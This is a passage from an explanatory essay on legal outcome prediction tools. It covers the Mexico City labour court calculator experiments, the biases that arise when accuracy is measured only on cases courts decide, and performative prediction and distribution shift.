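| 2: October 2016 to February 2017 | Parties at first hearings, in five subcourts | 1,096 | 16.5% the same day | 3.9 points |
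| 3: May 2017 to August 2018 | Workers who had not yet hired a lawyer or sued | 1,929 | 38.7% within two months | 6.4 points |

In the first phase, the researchers received a list of the next day's hearings each night and randomly assigned half of the eligible cases to get the calculator. In the later phases, they randomised by day, so everyone who came on the same day received the same treatment. The effects in the first and third phases are statistically significant, but the effect in the second is just short of significance even at a lenient threshold.

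Everyone present at a first-phase hearing received the same printed sheet. One sample sheet was for a man who had earned 350 pesos a day and worked in the job for just over six years. He was legally entitled to at least 44,110 pesos, about $2,200. The calculator estimated a 65% chance of a settlement, worth about 26,000 pesos after ten months. He had a 3% chance of a ruling worth about 51,000 pesos, but only after nearly two and a half years, and a 26% chance of dropping the case and getting nothing. Averaged over all possible outcomes, his claim was worth 18,699 pesos, less than half his legal entitlement. A member of the research team spent about five minutes explaining the figures, then asked both sides if they wanted to delay the hearing and negotiate with one of the court's conciliators.

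In the second phase, both sides saw the expected settlement, but the rest of the sheet differed. Workers saw how often people like them collected nothing. Employers saw the average amount collected by workers who won, and how much the law required them to pay. Each side saw the figures most likely to make it settle. A vendor selling to one side would not prepare such sheets for both, so this phase is a weaker guide to commercial tools than the first.

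The forecasts changed workers' expectations only slightly. Workers in the third phase initially put their chance of winning at 89% on average. After seeing the calculator's forecast, 30% of them lowered their estimate, and the average fell by 6 percentage points. If the calculator's forecasts for this group were similar to those in the first two phases, workers moved only about an eighth of the way towards them. In the theoretical example, both sides gave a trusted shared forecast 80% of the weight. Real litigants using a statistical tool for the first time seem to trust it far less, but even this small shift came with more settlements.

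### The worker had to be in the room

Workers attended only 18% of the hearings in the first two phases, leaving the rest to their lawyers. When the worker attended, the calculator raised same-day settlements by about 15 percentage points, from 19% in the first phase and from 27% in the second. When only the lawyer was there, the calculator had no detectable effect.

The researchers assigned the calculator at random, so the comparison among workers who attended their hearings is fair, even though those workers may be more willing to settle than those who stayed away. To adjust for attendance, the researchers used the fact that the court sets hearing times at random and that workers are more likely to attend the earliest and latest ones. This adjustment hardly changed the result.

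Part of the difference could be procedural, because a worker has to approve a settlement in person (Woodruff, Sadka and Seira, 2018), so an absent worker can't easily settle that day. But if lawyers had passed the forecast on to absent workers, more of those cases should have settled over the following months. After 42 months, the calculator still had no detectable effect on them.

The researchers think this is because private lawyers have reasons to keep the forecast to themselves. These lawyers typically charge about $100 to file a case, far more than a standard filing costs them, and then take 30% of whatever the worker collects. A lawyer with more than 30 open cases can risk losing any one of them and wait years for a ruling, while an unemployed worker with a single case usually can't. When the worker attended with a private lawyer, the calculator raised the same-day settlement rate by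 around 20 percentage points. It had no detectable effect for workers with public lawyers, who earn a fixed salary, but there were only 132 such cases.

Commercial predictors are sold mainly to lawyers, insurers and funders. The closest parallel in the Mexican experiment is the hearings where only the lawyers saw the forecast, and there the calculator had no effect. Commercial buyers may respond differently, though. An American lawyer who earns nothing from a lost case has less reason to prolong a weak one than a lawyer who has already collected a filing fee, and an insurer that sees a low forecast has its own money at stake. Employers themselves attended only 1.4% of the hearings, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about defendants who see a forecast directly.

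Both sides also received the forecasts, whatever the prediction, so neither could hide an unfavourable one the way litigants do in Gans's model. The Mexican litigants had less reason to distrust a free forecast from researchers working with the court than a printout from their opponent.

It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the forecast. A third group in the first phase received no forecast but had to meet with a conciliator before the hearing. According to J-PAL's *Impact of Customized Information and Mediation on Labor Court Settlement Rates*, this raised same-day settlements by about 5 percentage points, as much as the calculator did. Sadka and Molina (2025), in *Labour Justice Reform in Mexico*, instead report a relative increase of 25% for the conciliators and 33% to 50% for the calculator.

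A leaflet that only advertised the conciliators had no effect, so the calculator did more than remind people they could settle. But the calculator's sheet also told workers what the law entitled them to, which most of them didn't know. A law firm or an insurer already knows the law, so it would gain only the forecast.

The litigants didn't simply settle for the amount the calculator predicted. Only 29% of settlements in the calculator group were within 25% of the predicted amount, compared with 24% in the control group, which never saw the prediction.

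### How the lawsuits ended

By 2020, about 88% of the lawsuits from the first two phases were over. Court records for 1,723 of them show these outcomes:

| Outcome by 2020 | Without the calculator | With the calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | 41.3% | 47.8% |
| Judge ruled for the worker | 6.2% | 5.8% |
| Judge ruled against the worker | 26.9% | 19.6% |
| Expired or dropped | 13.6% | 13.7% |
| Still open | 11.9% | 13.1% |

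The working paper's introduction reports 6.7% more settlements, 7.3% fewer lost judgments and 0.4% fewer won judgments in the calculator group. The table shows that these differences are in percentage points and that the settlement figure should be 6.5. In relative terms, the calculator group had 27% fewer lost judgments.

The percentages imply that workers won 40 of 214 rulings (18.7%) without the calculator and 62 of 273 (22.7%) with it. Someone who always predicted that the worker would lose would have been right in 81% of the rulings without the calculator and 77% of those with it. A selection effect from a forecast might look like this, but there are several reasons to doubt that the calculator caused the difference.

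With so few rulings, a difference of 4 points could easily be due to chance. The two groups also had different mixes of cases. About half of the cases without the calculator came from the first phase, compared with 29% of those with it, because the researchers gave the calculator to a larger share of cases in the second phase. First-phase cases could be at any stage, including old ones that had already failed to settle, so the calculator group would probably have had more settlements and fewer rulings even if nobody had read the sheets.

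Sadka and colleagues' other results suggest that the imbalance matters a great deal. When they adjust for subcourt, which removes most of it, the calculator's effect on settlements after 42 months is about 9 points if the worker attended the hearing and minus 2 points if not. Since workers attended 18% of hearings, the average effect is close to zero. There is therefore little reason to think the calculator caused the 6.5-point gap in settlements or the fall in lost judgments.

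Even the 9-point effect is uncertain, because a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in six if the calculator had no effect. In the CSAE podcast, Enrique Seira said the effect stayed constant for four years and the forecasts caused settlements that would not otherwise have happened. The working paper's estimates for workers who attended are consistent with this but don't establish it.

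The researchers also conclude that the extra settlements came almost entirely from cases the workers would have lost. But workers lost most rulings anyway, so most of the extra settlements would have come from losing cases even if the calculator had removed the same share of cases from the court's rulings at random. Lost judgments would then have fallen by 6.3 points and won ones by 1.5, compared with the actual 7.3 and 0.4. The forecast may have led weaker cases in particular to settle, but a difference of about one point is poor evidence of it.

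The evidence of selection by the amount at stake is stronger. The extra settlements came disproportionately from cases in which the calculator predicted a modest payment, so the remaining cases tended to have larger predicted payments. The uneven mix of phases is unlikely to explain this, because the second phase had higher-value cases and contributed more to the calculator group. In this respect, the forecasts seem to have changed which cases judges decided.

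### Nobody scored the forecasts again

The experiment produced 487 later rulings that could have been used to check the calculator's predictions. Sadka and colleagues report no such check in the main text of their working paper, where they test the calculator only on cases that ended before the experiment began. They wanted to find out whether information helps people settle, and for that purpose a credible forecast mattered more than a measurement of its accuracy.

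A list of verdicts wouldn't be enough to score the calculator's predictions. The historical records didn't distinguish workers who lost from workers who won but couldn't collect, so the calculator's figures for rulings are forecasts of payment. The table of outcomes, however, counts a worker as winning if the judge ruled in the worker's favour, whether or not the employer paid.

A rough comparison suggests that the calculator's training data may have overstated how often workers collect money after a ruling. Workers received money after 24% of the rulings among the 5,005 training cases. In the experiment, judges had ruled for 102 workers by 2020, but 50 of them had not yet collected anything, so at most 52 of the 487 rulings (11%) had led to any payment. Some employers may have paid later, and the training cases came from a different mix of subcourts and years. Still, the gap is large enough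 to justify a proper check, and one obvious possible cause is that the training data left out unfinished cases.

### Forecasts before a lawsuit begins

The third phase most closely resembles a member of the public consulting a predictor alone. The researchers approached dismissed workers at the court's information booth and gave some of them a forecast. Disputes involving these workers were more likely to settle before filing, even though the employers did not see the forecast. Most of the workers who received one had thought their case was much stronger than it was, and a more realistic view made them more likely to settle, although in theory a forecast seen by only one side can cause trials.

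A later version of this experiment combined the forecast with an invitation to a conciliation meeting, which the worker delivered to the employer. Sadka and Molina report that 51% of workers came to the meeting with their employer and 70% of those settled the same day, or 36% of all workers invited. That figure is hard to interpret without a comparison group, because 39% of the third-phase workers who received no forecast also settled within two months.

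In 2019, Mexico made conciliation compulsory before a dismissed worker can sue. The conciliation centres must give both sides neutral legal information, and the worker has to attend in person. A lawyer can accompany the worker but can't represent them. The experiments influenced these rules, and Sadka helped draft the procedure. National statistics show fewer lawsuits and more settlements since the reform, according to Sadka and Molina. But the reform also replaced the old labour courts and changed how employers receive notice of a claim, so the figures can't show how information alone affects filings. Sadka and colleagues had warned that if the calculator were widely used, quicker settlements might attract more dismissed workers to the courts and offset part of the reduction in the backlog.

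Litigants may respond differently if they expect the judge to consult the same software. The Mexican judges ruled without the calculator, so a worker who ignored a 41% forecast could still hope the judge would see the case differently. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Algorithm*, a talk at the University of Hong Kong, Niblett (2025) described an empirical study of how algorithmic predictions affect settlements, and raised the possibility of judges using the predictions too. Niblett, who co-founded the legal prediction company Blue J, expects such tools to increase settlement rates, but the summary of the talk includes no results.

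## How a changed set of decided cases biases accuracy estimates

Even if the researchers in Mexico City had compared their calculator's predictions with the later rulings, they would not have learned how often it was right about the lawsuits that settled, which outnumbered those that ended in a ruling.

Data on bail have the same gap. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, points out that a judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether that defendant would have come back to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) had data on 758,027 people arrested in New York City. They could predict what every defendant would do if released, but could check the prediction only for those whom judges released. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D’Amour (2025)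 describes the general difficulty that the data for testing a new system come from the decisions the system is meant to improve. With lawsuits, the predictor may already have influenced those decisions.

X stands for the features of a dispute that the tool takes in. S is the score it computes from them, here the probability that the plaintiff would win (in the Priest-Klein formulas, S is the cost of settling). Y is 1 if the court would rule for the plaintiff and 0 if it would rule for the defendant. D is 1 if a court does rule and 0 if the dispute ends some other way. A vendor can know X and S for every dispute that a customer enters, but it learns Y only when D is 1.

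### Accuracy for which disputes?

A predictor's accuracy depends on the set of disputes it is measured on. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) therefore defines a model's performance as its average error over a stated target population, the set of cases on which someone wants to know how well the model performs.

A lawyer who uses a predictor to choose clients needs its accuracy across all disputes, including those that end without a lawsuit, as almost half of the New York injury claims did. An insurer setting aside money for pending lawsuits needs its accuracy for filed cases. A researcher who wants to know whether a tool has got worse since its release needs its accuracy for the cases that courts would have decided without it, because the tests before release used cases of that kind. After the release, nobody can say exactly which cases those are.

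Court records can suit one of these users and mislead another. Meng (2018) argues in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* that the quality of any dataset depends on the question being asked, so the same data can be excellent for one purpose and useless for another.

### Does a settled case have an outcome?

In the Priest-Klein model, the strength of the case fixes the ruling in advance, but real rulings depend partly on who makes them. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the assignment of bail judges to New York defendants as close to random, because it depends on who was working in the courtroom at the time. Some of those judges are much stricter than others. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law*, drawing on half a million asylum decisions by 441 judges, argues that many influences on a judge never appear in any dataset.

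Giving a settled case a probability of a plaintiff win is more realistic than giving it a fixed result. If the judges who might have heard the case would have ruled for the plaintiff 60% of the time, a tool that picks the plaintiff has a 60% chance of being right. Averaging these chances over all disputes, including those that courts never decide, gives an overall accuracy.

However, a 60% case may be uncertain for different reasons. Lera and colleagues could not tell whether the hardest cases in their data were hard because the law left the answer open or because the court file lacked important evidence. If evidence was missing, a better-informed tool could do better than 60%. If the law left the answer open, a tool could do better only by knowing more about the judge.

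Y also depends on how the case would have reached a ruling. A debtor who ignores a claim loses by default, but the same debtor might win with a lawyer. Defining Y as "what the court would rule" therefore requires specifying a procedure, such as both sides continuing with their current lawyers and evidence.

Doctors face a similar problem after a cardiac arrest. If they withdraw life support from a patient they expect not to recover, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) scores predictions separately for two groups, using standard measures where the outcome is certain and experts' guesses about what would have happened where it isn't. The malpractice researchers similarly had experts read the files of settled claims. Such guesses are useful, but a tool may agree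 with the experts only because it makes the same mistakes.

### The size of the bias

Let "correct" be 1 if the tool favours the side for which the court would rule, and 0 if it favours the other side. Write E for an average over the target population and P(D) for the share of disputes that courts decide. Accuracy among decided cases is:

E[correct | D = 1] = E[correct × D] / P(D)

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

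Cov(correct, D) = E[correct × D] − E[correct] × P(D)

Solving this for E[correct × D] and putting the result into the first line gives:

accuracy among decided cases = overall accuracy + Cov(correct, D) / P(D)

The covariance is negative if courts mostly decide the disputes that the tool gets wrong, and positive if they mostly decide the ones it gets right. Meng gives this identity for any average taken from incomplete data and stresses that it is exact, since it is only algebra and assumes nothing about how the data were recorded. However, nobody can calculate the covariance from decided cases alone, because that requires knowing how often the tool was right about the undecided ones.

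In an invented example, 600 of 1,000 disputes are clear, and the tool picks the right side in 95% of them. The other 400 are close, and it picks the right side in 60%. Courts decide some disputes of each kind, and within each kind the tool is equally accurate on decided and undecided disputes.

| | Clear | Close | Tool correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All disputes | 600 | 400 | 810 of 1,000 | 81% |
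| Decided before the tool's release | 180 | 200 | 291 of 380 | 77% |
| Decided after the tool's release | 30 | 160 | about 125 of 190 | 66% |

Before the tool is released, most clear disputes already settle, so its measured accuracy is 4 points lower than its accuracy across all disputes. After the release, litigants see the forecasts and settle most of the remaining clear disputes, because a forecast near 95% leaves less room to disagree than one near 50%. Measured accuracy drops by another 11 points, even though the tool and the rulings courts would have made are unchanged.

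In the formula, the covariance goes from −0.017 to −0.029, while P(D) goes from 0.38 to 0.19. Dividing one by the other gives biases of −4.4 and −15.5 percentage points. Meng also rewrites the identity as a product of three factors, in which f is the share of cases observed:

bias = correlation between correct and D × √((1 − f)/f) × standard deviation of correct

The correlation roughly doubles, from −0.09 to −0.19. The middle factor rises from 1.3 to 2.1 because courts decide half as many disputes. A predictor that led courts to decide fewer disputes would therefore increase the bias even if the correlation did not change.

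Collecting more rulings doesn't reduce the bias if they come about in the same way. With 190 rulings, the 95% confidence interval for the tool's accuracy is 59% to 72%. With 19,000, it narrows to 65% to 66%, but the estimate is just as far from 81%. Meng gives the example of the 2016 American presidential election. If 2.3 million people had reported whether they would vote for Donald Trump, with a correlation of only −0.005 between supporting him and responding, the estimate of his support would have been about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400.

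The bias can also go the other way. Suppose the 600 clear disputes are mostly unpaid debts, and 360 of them end in default judgments because the debtor never replies. Most of the close disputes settle, and courts decide 80. The tool is right in 390 of the 440 decided cases, or 89%, which is 8 points too high. This pattern is common in real courts, where many undefended claims end in default. Whether a test on decided cases overstates or understates a predictor's accuracy depends largely on what happens to the clear disputes.

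### When calibration survives

Calibration holds up better than accuracy, provided that D depends only on S and on chance. Take 100 disputes with a forecast of 90%, of which plaintiffs would win 90. If ten of them go to a ruling for reasons unrelated to their merits, plaintiffs should win about nine. In symbols:

P(Y = 1 | S, D = 1) = P(Y = 1 | S)

If the tool in the worked example gave the likelier side a 95% chance of winning in every clear dispute and a 60% chance in every close one, it would be perfectly calibrated in all three rows of the table, even though its accuracy would range from 81% to 66%.

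van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, proves a similar result for medicine. If two hospitals differ only in the mix of patients they see, a model that predicts a future outcome from its causes stays calibrated when it moves from one to the other, but its AUC changes. Lawsuits resemble this kind of prediction because the facts of a dispute come before the ruling. The result doesn't apply when something else about the setting also affects the outcome.

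A tool can lose its calibration if settlement depends on a feature that the tool doesn't account for properly. Suppose it predicts an 80% chance of a plaintiff win for both injury and employment claims, when plaintiffs would win 90% of the injury claims and 70% of the employment claims. With equal numbers of each, the prediction is right on average. If the injury claims settle, plaintiffs win only 70% of the remaining cases, while the tool still predicts 80%.

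The more serious threat is information that the tool never had. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two situations in lending. A bank that approves loans strictly by its scoring model selects borrowers on recorded features. But staff may also overrule the model, for instance by rejecting applicants because of court judgments that the model has no data on. The recorded features alone then no longer explain who got a loan.

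Suppose a tool gives each of 100 homeowners a 90% chance of winning a claim over a leaking roof. In 75 of the claims, the contract is straightforward and the homeowner would certainly win. The other 25 contracts contain an exclusion clause that the tool doesn't read, and those homeowners would win 60% of the time. If all 100 claims were decided, homeowners would win 90 of them (75 plus 15), which matches the forecast.

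The insurers' lawyers do read the contracts. They settle 70 of the 75 straightforward claims and fight 15 of the 25 that have an exclusion clause. Courts decide those 20 remaining claims, and homeowners win 14 of them, or 70%: all five straightforward ones and nine of the 15 with the clause. Anyone who checks the 90% forecasts against rulings will conclude that the tool is overconfident by 20 points. Homeowners would have won 76 of the 80 settled claims, or 95%, so the tool was slightly underconfident about those.

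A vendor who lowered every 90% forecast to 70% in response would make the tool wrong for homeowners in general. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove that retraining only on observed outcomes can produce a model as far from the right one as the range of possible models allows, even if the predictions don't affect anyone's behaviour.

Low forecasts can be affected in a similar way. Plaintiffs who carry on after a forecast of 10% may have a witness the court file doesn't mention, and so win more than 10% of the rulings. The tool then looks overconfident at both ends of the scale. If only defendants have extra information, as in the surgeon example, those with the best defences go to trial, and plaintiffs win less often than predicted at every forecast level.

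Researchers could easily mistake this for a change in the law. Ulichney and Coston note that selective labels can make the relationship between the features and the outcome appear to shift when only the set of visible outcomes has changed. In the roof example, courts would seem to have turned against homeowners. The assumption that recorded features explain who gets a ruling can't be tested directly with the same records. When a decision-maker knows more than those records contain, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can only narrow performance to a range, not a single figure.

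Calibration suffers more if people's private reasons for fighting a case are good ones. The bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues is mildly reassuring on this point. Their algorithm gave the riskiest 1% of defendants a 62.6% chance of failing to appear. Judges released almost half of them, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. The gap would have been wider if the judges had been very good at spotting defendants who would appear. A simple rule that imitated the judges' usual decisions also did better than the judges, which suggests that their reasons for departing from those decisions were mostly noise.

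Litigants' decisions can also be noisy. When an overconfident worker, like many in Mexico City, refuses a settlement, the refusal is no evidence about the merits. If most refusals were of this kind, the 90% forecasts would still come true about 90% of the time among decided cases. But an insurer's lawyer who refuses to settle after finding an exclusion clause is acting on the merits. Calibration on decided cases is therefore probably more trustworthy where people litigate from overconfidence than where experienced defendants choose which cases to contest.

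### Rankings, squared errors and base rates

AUC falls when the range of scores narrows, even if every probability is right. Suppose a perfectly calibrated tool assigns a probability of 90% to 100 disputes, 50% to another 100 and 10% to a third 100. If courts decided them all, the AUC would be 0.86, counting ties as half. Now suppose courts decide fewer disputes of every kind, especially one-sided ones, and rule on only ten of the 90% disputes, 50 of the 50% disputes and ten of the 10% disputes. The AUC falls to 0.70 because there are now few pairs of a 90% case and a 10% case, which are easy to rank correctly.

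The Brier score also worsens, from 0.14 to 0.20, where a constant 50% forecast would score 0.25. The tool's measured advantage over that constant forecast shrinks by more than half, even though its forecasts are no worse.

van Amsterdam looked for this effect in a published review of heart disease models, using 1,170 tests of 342 models on new groups of patients. As the theory predicts, AUC varied more for models that predict a future outcome than for those that diagnose a present one. But only 16 of the tests were of diagnostic models, so the comparison is weak.

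van Amsterdam also draws a less obvious conclusion. If a model's AUC and calibration both stay the same in a new setting, the setting probably wasn't very different, so the test was an easy one. If AUC changes and calibration doesn't, there is better reason to trust the model elsewhere. For an outcome predictor, a falling AUC with steady calibration therefore points to a narrower mix of cases more than to a worse tool. It still says little about the disputes that settled, since people may have settled them because of facts the tool lacked.

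The base rate also changes with the set of cases. In the worked example, suppose courts would rule for the defendant in 70% of clear disputes and half of close ones. Someone who always answered "defendant" would be right in 62% of all disputes, 59% of those decided before the tool's release and 53% of those decided afterwards. The tool's accuracy is higher than this by 19, 17 and 12 points respectively. Subtracting the base rate therefore removes only part of the bias, because the tool's lead is still 7 points smaller in disputes decided after the release than in all disputes, while its accuracy is 15 points lower.

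In the debt example, if plaintiffs win all 360 default judgments and half of the 80 contested cases, the base rate of plaintiff wins is 91%. Always predicting that the plaintiff wins would therefore be more accurate than the tool, which is right 89% of the time.

### Comparing tools and years

Testing two tools on the same decided cases is not a fair comparison if one of them helped to select the cases. Hand and Adams (2011), in *Selection Bias in Credit Scorecard Evaluation*, imagine a bank that has approved loans with an old scoring model and wants to know whether a new one is better. The bank knows only how its approved customers repaid, so everyone with a low score from the old model is missing, which cuts off part of that model's range. The new model scores some people differently, so it keeps more of its range and gets a higher AUC. In their simulations this happens even when the two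 models are equally good, and the new model's false advantage grows as the two sets of scores become less alike.

Hand and Adams then tested this on loan records from a large British bank. They built an old model with six variables and a new one with 15, and compared them on 22,000 further cases. On the full set, the old model was slightly better, with an AUC of 0.681 against 0.676. On the 80% of customers whom the old model rated best, the new model had the higher AUC, 0.661 against 0.633. A bank with only the second comparison would have paid to replace the old model, even though it was slightly better on the full set.

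Both AUCs were lower among the selected customers, whereas Kozodoi and colleagues warn that testing a scoring model on accepted applicants overestimates its performance. So we can't assume the direction of the bias, even within lending. Kozodoi and colleagues could check against a sample of loans a lender had approved at random, but litigation has no ready equivalent.

Selection based on an outcome predictor removes cases at both ends of its range of predictions. Suppose an insurer settles or drops every dispute except those to which tool A gives exactly a 50% chance. Tool A gives all the remaining disputes the same score, so its AUC on them is 0.5, however good it is in general. Any rival with a little independent information will have a higher AUC on these disputes. The insurer might then switch to the rival, but a few years later, once the new tool had been used to select disputes, it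 would be at the same disadvantage.

Selection can also hide a real difference between tools. Lera and colleagues compared their full model with a simpler version that had only basic facts about each case. The full model was up to nine points more accurate on easy and moderately hard cases, but only about as accurate as the simpler one on the hardest. If forecasts lead the easier cases to settle, someone who tests both models on the remaining cases could conclude that the full model isn't worth using over the simpler one, even though it would have been more accurate on the cases that settled.

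Comparisons across years have the same weakness. Suppose a vendor improves the tool in the worked example so that it gets 65% of close disputes right instead of 60%, which raises its overall accuracy from 81% to 83%. If the vendor measured 77% before the release and measures the improved version on the cases decided afterwards, measured accuracy falls by 7 points, to 70%, even though the tool has improved.

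Accuracy figures for recent years are also distorted because some cases from those years are still open. Harder cases tend to last longer, so a figure for last year's filings covers mostly quick, easy cases. It will tend to drop as the slower cases finish, even if the tool hasn't changed.

The drop in a vendor's measured accuracy depends on how many litigants use the tool and whose cases the vendor counts. If only a tenth of the disputes in the worked example involve the predictor, accuracy on all public rulings falls from 77% to 76%, which is too small a change to notice. Accuracy on the vendor's own customers' cases still falls to 66%. Public court records therefore give a less biased test while a tool is new, but the bias grows as more people use it.

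This makes a claim such as "85% accurate" hard to interpret on its own. Pre/Dicta's figure for motions to dismiss fell by one point in two years. The drop could reflect changes in the software, the judges or the motions that lawyers chose to file, and an unchanged figure wouldn't have shown that the software was as good as before. A buyer would need to know which cases the vendor counted, what share of the relevant disputes ended in a ruling, whether litigants had already seen the forecasts, and how accurate it would have been to guess the same outcome every time.

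Some accuracy figures would be inflated even if courts decided every dispute, because the studies behind them "predict" a verdict from the text of the judgment, which already contains it. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, found this flaw in many studies.

### Do only decided cases matter?

A vendor might reply that users should care only about decided cases. If a dispute settles, no court contradicts the forecast, and both sides have agreed to the result. On this view, the tool's true accuracy after release is 66%, and the 81% figure describes rulings that never happen.

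But people use a forecast before they know whether a court will decide the case, and a settlement depends on what each side thinks a court would do. A bad forecast may have cost the roofer's insurer a lot of money, although no judge was involved. In the worked example, the tool is wrong about 190 of the 1,000 disputes, and after its release about 125 of those mistakes are in disputes that no court decides. Most of the harm from bad forecasts could therefore occur in disputes that the measured accuracy leaves out.

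The objection is sounder for someone who already knows that the case will go to a ruling. A homeowner whose insurer has turned down every reasonable offer knows something that the tool didn't take into account. In the example of the 100 roofs, that homeowner's chance of winning is 70%, so the record of decided cases is a better guide than the tool's 90%. The 90% is still right for homeowners with the same score in general, so it remains the better guide for one who has not yet made an offer.

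## Performative prediction and distribution shift

So far, we have assumed that the tool stays the same while the set of decided cases changes. In practice, vendors retrain their tools on new rulings, so a selection effect that distorts one year's accuracy figure can also distort the next year's forecasts.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a vendor used to build or test a model and the data the model is now applied to. As before, X stands for the recorded features of a dispute and Y for the ruling.

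The simplest kind of distribution shift is a changed case mix, which statisticians call covariate shift. The distribution of X changes, but the chance of winning for any given X stays the same. Suppose 90% of a court's cases are building disputes, in which plaintiffs win 40% of the time, and 10% are claims over unreturned deposits, in which they win 80% of the time. A free app then makes it easy to claim a deposit back, and these claims grow to half of the court's cases. The plaintiff win rate rises from 44% to 60%, although neither type of claim has become easier to win. An analyst can spot this shift before any new rulings arrive, because the features are already in the filings.

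Prediction can also cause label shift, in which the frequency of each outcome changes but the features of won cases and of lost cases stay the same. Suppose an insurer faces 1,000 injury claims, of which courts would uphold 500. A medical report supports 70% of these sound claims and 30% of the unsound ones. The insurer's investigators find out which claims are sound, and the insurer settles 300 of those, regardless of whether a report supports them. Courts decide the other 200 sound claims and all 500 unsound ones. Reports still support 70% of the sound claims and 30% of the unsound ones, but the plaintiff win rate falls from 50% to 29%.

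The win rate has fallen from 70% to 48% for claimants with a medical report and from 30% to 15% for those without one. In both groups, the odds of winning (the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing) are two fifths of what they were, because only two fifths of the sound claims still reach a ruling. Multiplying the odds in every forecast by two fifths therefore corrects the forecasts for decided cases, but makes them wrong for the 1,000 claims as a whole. To confirm this explanation, an analyst would check that 70% of won cases and 30% of lost cases still include a medical report.

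The relation between a case's facts and its outcome can also change, which *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) calls posterior drift. Suppose a country's highest court rules that exclusion clauses in roofing contracts are unenforceable. Homeowners with such a clause in their contracts now win 95% of the time, up from 60%, while the win rate for other homeowners stays the same. The evidence of drift would be a jump in the win rate at the date of the ruling, only in cases with the clause.

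A predictor can produce what looks like any of these shifts without any judge ruling differently. If people settle according to features the tool records, the mix of those features among decided cases changes. If they settle according to who would win, how often each side wins among decided cases changes. If they settle according to facts the tool doesn't record, as the insurers did in the 100-roofs example, the relation between the recorded features and the ruling appears to change.

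An analyst could distinguish a change in the law from a change in who settles by comparing two courts that apply the same law, where litigants use the predictor in only one. A new legal rule should change outcomes in both courts, while a new settlement pattern should change them only in the court where litigants use the predictor. More than one shift can also happen at once, so Ulichney and Coston work on evaluating a model before its release when the case mix has changed and outcomes are visible only for selected cases.

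### Forecasts that change the data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study shifts that a model itself causes. In their main example, a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), explains that the word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language. "I apologize" is a performative utterance because saying it is the act of apologizing.

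The problem is much older than machine learning. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because any influential forecast would change the economy it described. Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon answered in 1954 that a forecast can change events and still come true, as the survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts. Let R(p) be the outcome that follows when someone publishes the forecast p, with both numbers between 0 and 1. If R is continuous, its graph is an unbroken line from the left side of a square to the right, so it must touch the diagonal at some point, where R(p) = p and the forecast is correct.

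Grunberg and Modigliani also distinguished private forecasts, which do not affect the outcome, from public ones. In this sense, a forecast that persuades an insurer to pay is public even if only two people see it, while one that a lawyer reads and ignores is private.

Perdomo and colleagues write θ for a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its forecasts. The distribution map, D(θ), gives the distribution of features and outcomes that results once people act on the model. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on a case z, such as its squared error, then the model's performative risk is:

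PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

A model's parameters determine both its forecasts and the cases on which those forecasts are scored. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of any model. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data that its own use produced, so retraining on that data gives the same model.

These are different goals, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin. In a hypothetical version with lawsuits, workers with a written contract win 60% of their cases and workers without one win 40% when every forecast is 50%. But lawyers work harder on cases with good forecasts, so the true chance of winning rises 0.3 points for each point the forecast is above 50% and falls 0.3 points for each point it is below.

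The stable model gives workers with a contract a 64.3% chance of winning, and they win 64.3% of the time (60% plus 0.3 times 14.3 points). The optimal model gives them 75%, but they then win only 67.5% of the time. It also exaggerates for workers without a contract, giving them 25% when they win 32.5% of the time. Its average squared error is still lower than the stable model's, at 0.225 compared with 0.230, because the exaggerated forecasts make the outcomes more one-sided and so easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning.

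### When retraining converges

Most vendors would respond to a shift by retraining. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model under a condition on three quantities:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the parameters of two models are a certain distance apart, the distributions they produce are at most ε times that distance apart. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least work it would take to reshape one into the other.
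- β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data change.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. If it is above zero, there is one best model for any given set of data.

If ε is less than γ/β, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If any one of these assumptions doesn't hold, retraining can fail to converge. Perdomo and colleagues give an extreme example that can be adapted to courts. Suppose that when the published forecast is 50% or more, defendants settle every sound claim, so plaintiffs lose every case that courts decide. When the forecast is lower, defendants settle only the unsound claims, so plaintiffs win every decided case. The vendor's forecast will then alternate between 0% and 100% forever.

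Perdomo and colleagues also show that stable and optimal models are close together when the data respond only weakly to the model. They can be far apart when the response is stronger, so *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) looks for ways to minimise performative risk directly. This is harder because, as Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, the data a model produced are enough to check that it is stable, but not that it is optimal, which requires knowing what data every other model would have produced.

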